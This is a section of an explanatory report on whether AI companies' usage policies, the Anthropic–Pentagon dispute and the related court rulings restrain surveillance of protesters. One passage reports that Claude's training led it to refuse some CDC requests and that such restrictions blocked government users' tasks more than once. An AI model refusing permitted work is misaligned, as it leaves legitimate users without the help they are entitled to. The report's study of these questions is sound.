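| US city bans | Enforced in places | Other agencies, private networks and federal agents |
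| 2023 Homeland Security directive | On paper, then rescinded | The next administration could withdraw it |
| Detroit's settlement on arrests | Enforced | Court oversight lasts four years |
| Deletion of non-matches and fresh watchlists in London | On paper | Outsiders cannot check either |
| London's deployment log | Published, but not a limit | Omits the reasons for deployments |

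## Do the usage policies of AI companies and vendors restrain surveillance?

AI companies can forbid surveillance in their usage policies without waiting for a legislature or a court. They can act on those policies by turning down customers, closing accounts or training models to refuse certain requests, though the first two work only if the company knows what its customers are doing. By the grades applied to laws, some of these policies count as enforced, because companies have refused or cut off users. None counts as measured, because nobody has published figures showing that police or employers watched fewer protesters or workers because of one.

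### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's rules on policing are stricter than those of the other large developers. Its *Usage Policy* bars customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, online activity or associations, whether live or from older data. Examples of banned uses include facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. Customers also may not use Claude to suggest whom police should investigate or arrest, or to unmask anonymous accounts to watch or harass the people behind them.

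These rules would have covered most of the surveillance of protesters and observers described so far if agencies had used Claude for it. Anthropic also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so its rules would probably exclude employers' programs that estimate staff mood from workplace messages.

Other uses are less clear. Anthropic allows aggregated analysis unless the customer uses it for a banned purpose. The Whole Foods map scored stores rather than individual workers, so a similar map might qualify, as might a model that estimates the chance of a protest in each city. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), police may also use its models for back-office and analytical work. Summarizing a case file probably qualifies, but summarizing a suspect's posts could count as monitoring.

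The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The public cannot tell from the policy which agencies have such terms.

The other large developers leave more to the law. The table gives the date of each version.

| Company | Closest rule on surveillance | Main opening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | No tracking without consent, facial recognition, predictive policing or monitoring in investigations | Separate terms for some governments |
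| OpenAI (October 2025) | No live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, and no unauthorized monitoring | "Unauthorized" may exclude monitoring that the law allows |
| Google (December 2024) | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | Google may make exceptions where it sees a substantial public benefit |
| Meta, for Llama 3.1 (2024) | No collecting of sensitive personal information without the rights and consents the law requires | Users run the model themselves |
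| xAI (January 2025) | Obey the law and respect people's privacy | No specific rule on police |

A rule that forbids only illegal surveillance adds little where the law is permissive. Most American police, for example, may legally read public posts about a march and search footage of it for faces. Google used to promise not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms, but it dropped that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025.

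### Refusing police contractors

Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that Anthropic had recently turned down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement agencies and wanted an exception to its usage policy for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could do with Claude.

The report came from two senior officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials had reason to complain about the company but no obvious reason to invent a refusal. They also said that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, so the contractors could not simply switch to an equally good one.

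The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, for political reasons, and objected that the rules did not define domestic surveillance. The objection to the wording is fair, because a contractor needs to know whether the supplier will allow a product before building it. The current policy is more specific.

The effect of the refusal is unclear. The contractors may have dropped the work, done it by hand or waited for another model to get clearance. ICE also had other suppliers, including Clearview AI and Zignal.

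Microsoft provided a better-documented example that September. After the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, the company investigated and announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The case concerned a military occupation rather than protests, but it shows that a supplier can cut off services that a government uses for surveillance. However, Microsoft learned of the surveillance only through a newspaper investigation, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

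### Accounts linked to China

OpenAI has published more examples of enforcement than its competitors, mostly against users who hid their identities. In February 2025 it banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), the users wrote sales pitches for a tool that would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to Chinese authorities.

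The users asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify those claims, which came from people trying to sell something. The users also had ChatGPT translate and analyze screenshots, some of which showed announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

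Two later rounds of bans had a weaker connection to Western protests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes one user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan Western social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom police considered high-risk. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

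OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the third case. Users asked ChatGPT to assess the risks to public opinion from protests and other events, apparently in China. They also asked for a concept for a system to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons." ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

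These bans are good evidence that OpenAI enforces its policy against some users. However, all three cases involved people apparently linked to China, and none involved a police force or employer in a democracy. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so it could ban the accounts without deciding whether a legal police operation had gone too far.

### When the company has no account to close

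OpenAI's ban on the Peer Review accounts ended the help their users got with code and sales material, but probably did not stop the tool. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its models. The code referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which the users appeared to run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

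Anyone who downloads an open-weight model agrees to a license, and Meta's license includes a usage policy. But Meta does not see what a downloaded model reads or writes, and it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Meta can enforce the policy only if it learns about a violation some other way and can sue the user, which would be difficult in China.

A model this small is good enough for much of the work, because labeling a post as a call to protest is a simple task. If one graphics card can run a model that processes 5,000 words a second, and the average post is 50 words long, the card can label 100 posts a second, or 8.6 million a day. Labeling the eight billion posts a day that Zignal advertises would take more than 900 cards, but ten would be enough if a keyword search first removed 99 percent of the posts. A police department or a large employer could afford ten cards.

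OpenAI's June 2026 report adds that China's approach to covert online operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. The people OpenAI caught may therefore be the careless ones. In a democracy, an agency could use the same models to replace a supplier that refused to help with monitoring, although it would need staff to set them up.

### The Pentagon demands all lawful uses

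In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow Claude "for all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under rules that were looser than the public ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

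Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." It also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Agencies may already read public posts and buy some kinds of data, and a model could combine them into a file on every person at a march. A rule that allows all lawful uses would allow this unless a court or Congress stopped it.

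Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for products that could endanger national security systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

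The Pentagon later emphasized reliability as well as control. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation had raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the deadline that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

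Amodei refused the demand on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, told staff to set up firewalls to block employees from using Claude.

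Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's systems were only contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing its policy there and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The version of Claude for national security agencies recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic could not read them. If the Pentagon had accepted the two limits and then broken them, the company might never have known.

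Claude can still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that such restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once.

### Two laws and two rulings

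Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March 2026 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had not given the company a chance to respond. The Pentagon no longer argued that Anthropic could secretly reach into models already in use, and conceded that its technology was no riskier than other AI models. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision that they were "very close" to an agreement, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company an unacceptable threat.

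Lin's ruling also overturned the order against contractors and barred several agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. The ruling therefore protects a company that publicly criticizes the government, but may not protect one that quietly refuses a contract.

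On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns a company's conduct, not its motives. It reasoned that Anthropic could deny the Pentagon some of Claude's functions by training its preferences into each new version. Anthropic argued that it could not alter a version already in use, but the majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

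The two decisions can stand together because the legal definitions differ:

- **The California case** concerned a procurement law under which an "adversary" must be able to sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- **The Washington case** concerned a 2018 law that covers the risk of manipulation by "any person." The majority held that this requires no bad motive.

The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin found that the government wanted to punish a critic, while the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

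For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Contractors can still do other business with Anthropic, and the agencies covered by Lin's ruling are free to use Claude again.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the president's side in three major cases since 2018.

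Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The 2018 law also gives this power to the heads of other federal agencies. If the ruling stands, Homeland Security could try to use it against a vendor that refused to let its software monitor protesters. State and local police have no such power, but they can switch to another vendor.

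Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that a company will sometimes enforce its policy at great cost. It told the California court that reinstating the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the refusal is not evidence that the policy reduced surveillance, because the dispute was about permission for future uses. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) also reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

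### OpenAI's terms on domestic surveillance

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* describes OpenAI and xAI as giving in to the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI did accept "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, but also published limits on domestic surveillance.

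The first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and cited existing surveillance laws. After critics objected that those laws allow a great deal of surveillance, OpenAI announced stronger wording in early March. Under it, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its models.

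The rule on bought data matters for protests because location records from data brokers can show who attended. American courts have not clearly gone that far. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for information that an agency collects while looking for something else. "U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents, so foreign students like those in the unions' lawsuit would have less protection. The terms also cover only the Pentagon, while most of the documented monitoring of American protesters involves Homeland Security and the police.

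OpenAI said it would keep its own safety software running and involve staff with security clearances, which could give it a better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called such protections "safety theater," but OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost, so his opinion deserves some caution. No one outside the two parties can check how the terms work, and no known case has tested them.

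### What earlier refusals changed

Geofeedia laid off about half its staff within weeks after Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off its access to their data in October 2016. In March 2017, Facebook and Instagram explicitly told developers not to use their data for surveillance tools.

Cutting off one vendor ended its access, but police continued to get posts from others, such as Dataminr. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the surveillance firm Voyager Labs in January 2023, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to copy data from over 600,000 people. Los Angeles police had tried Voyager's software in 2019.

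Within a few days in June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it. Microsoft said it had not been selling them the technology before then. Amazon made its suspension indefinite in 2021, and its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using the software.

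These decisions count as enforced in Amazon's case, but police could turn to specialist companies. Clearview AI said that about 2,400 American law enforcement agencies used its service in 2020 and 3,100 in 2021. The company had an interest in sounding popular, but its figures still make it hard to believe that the halts reduced police use of facial recognition nationwide.

Companies can also interpret their promises narrowly or go back on them. In 2023 the British Home Office gave IBM a £54.7 million contract for a biometric system that would include facial matching. IBM said this did not conflict with its 2020 commitment, because it was not selling general-purpose facial recognition for mass surveillance. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, promised in 2019 not to put face matching on them after its ethics board advised against it. In December 2025, police in Edmonton,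 Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people.

### Why specialist vendors matter more

Most of the tools used on protests would still work if chatbot makers withdrew completely from policing, because face searches, license plate readers and most predictive policing software do not need a chatbot.

| Tool | Suppliers | What a chatbot maker could withhold |
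|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Clearview AI, Idemia, Cognitec | Very little |
| License plate readers | Flock | Very little |
| Predictive policing | SoundThinking | Very little |
| Social media monitoring | Zignal, Penlink, Dataminr | Sorting, translation and summaries, which open-weight models can also do |
| Investigation databases | Palantir | Summaries and searches in plain language |

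Chatbots may matter more as agencies use them to combine records that analysts now search separately. But the chatbot maker often sells to a contractor, which builds a product and sells it to the police. Anthropic's policy applies to everyone in this chain, but the contractor knows much more than Anthropic about what officers do with the product.

Specialist vendors are in the best position to limit surveillance because they run the databases and can see the searches, but they have the least incentive, since surveillance is their business. Amazon could stop selling facial recognition to police without losing much profit, whereas Clearview would lose its main customers.

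Flock can see how police use its system, but its rules may do little to restrain them. Officers must enter a reason for each search, and the system logs it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained records of more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and reported that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with protests, including the No Kings rallies. The true number may be higher, because some officers enter only a vague reason, as a Tulsa County deputy did when he typed "investigation."

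In 2025, after reports that officers had used Flock's network for immigration enforcement and to look for a woman who had had an abortion, the company added filters in some states that reject searches whose stated reason mentions immigration or abortion. A similar filter could reject searches that mention "protest," but officers could get around it by entering a different reason.
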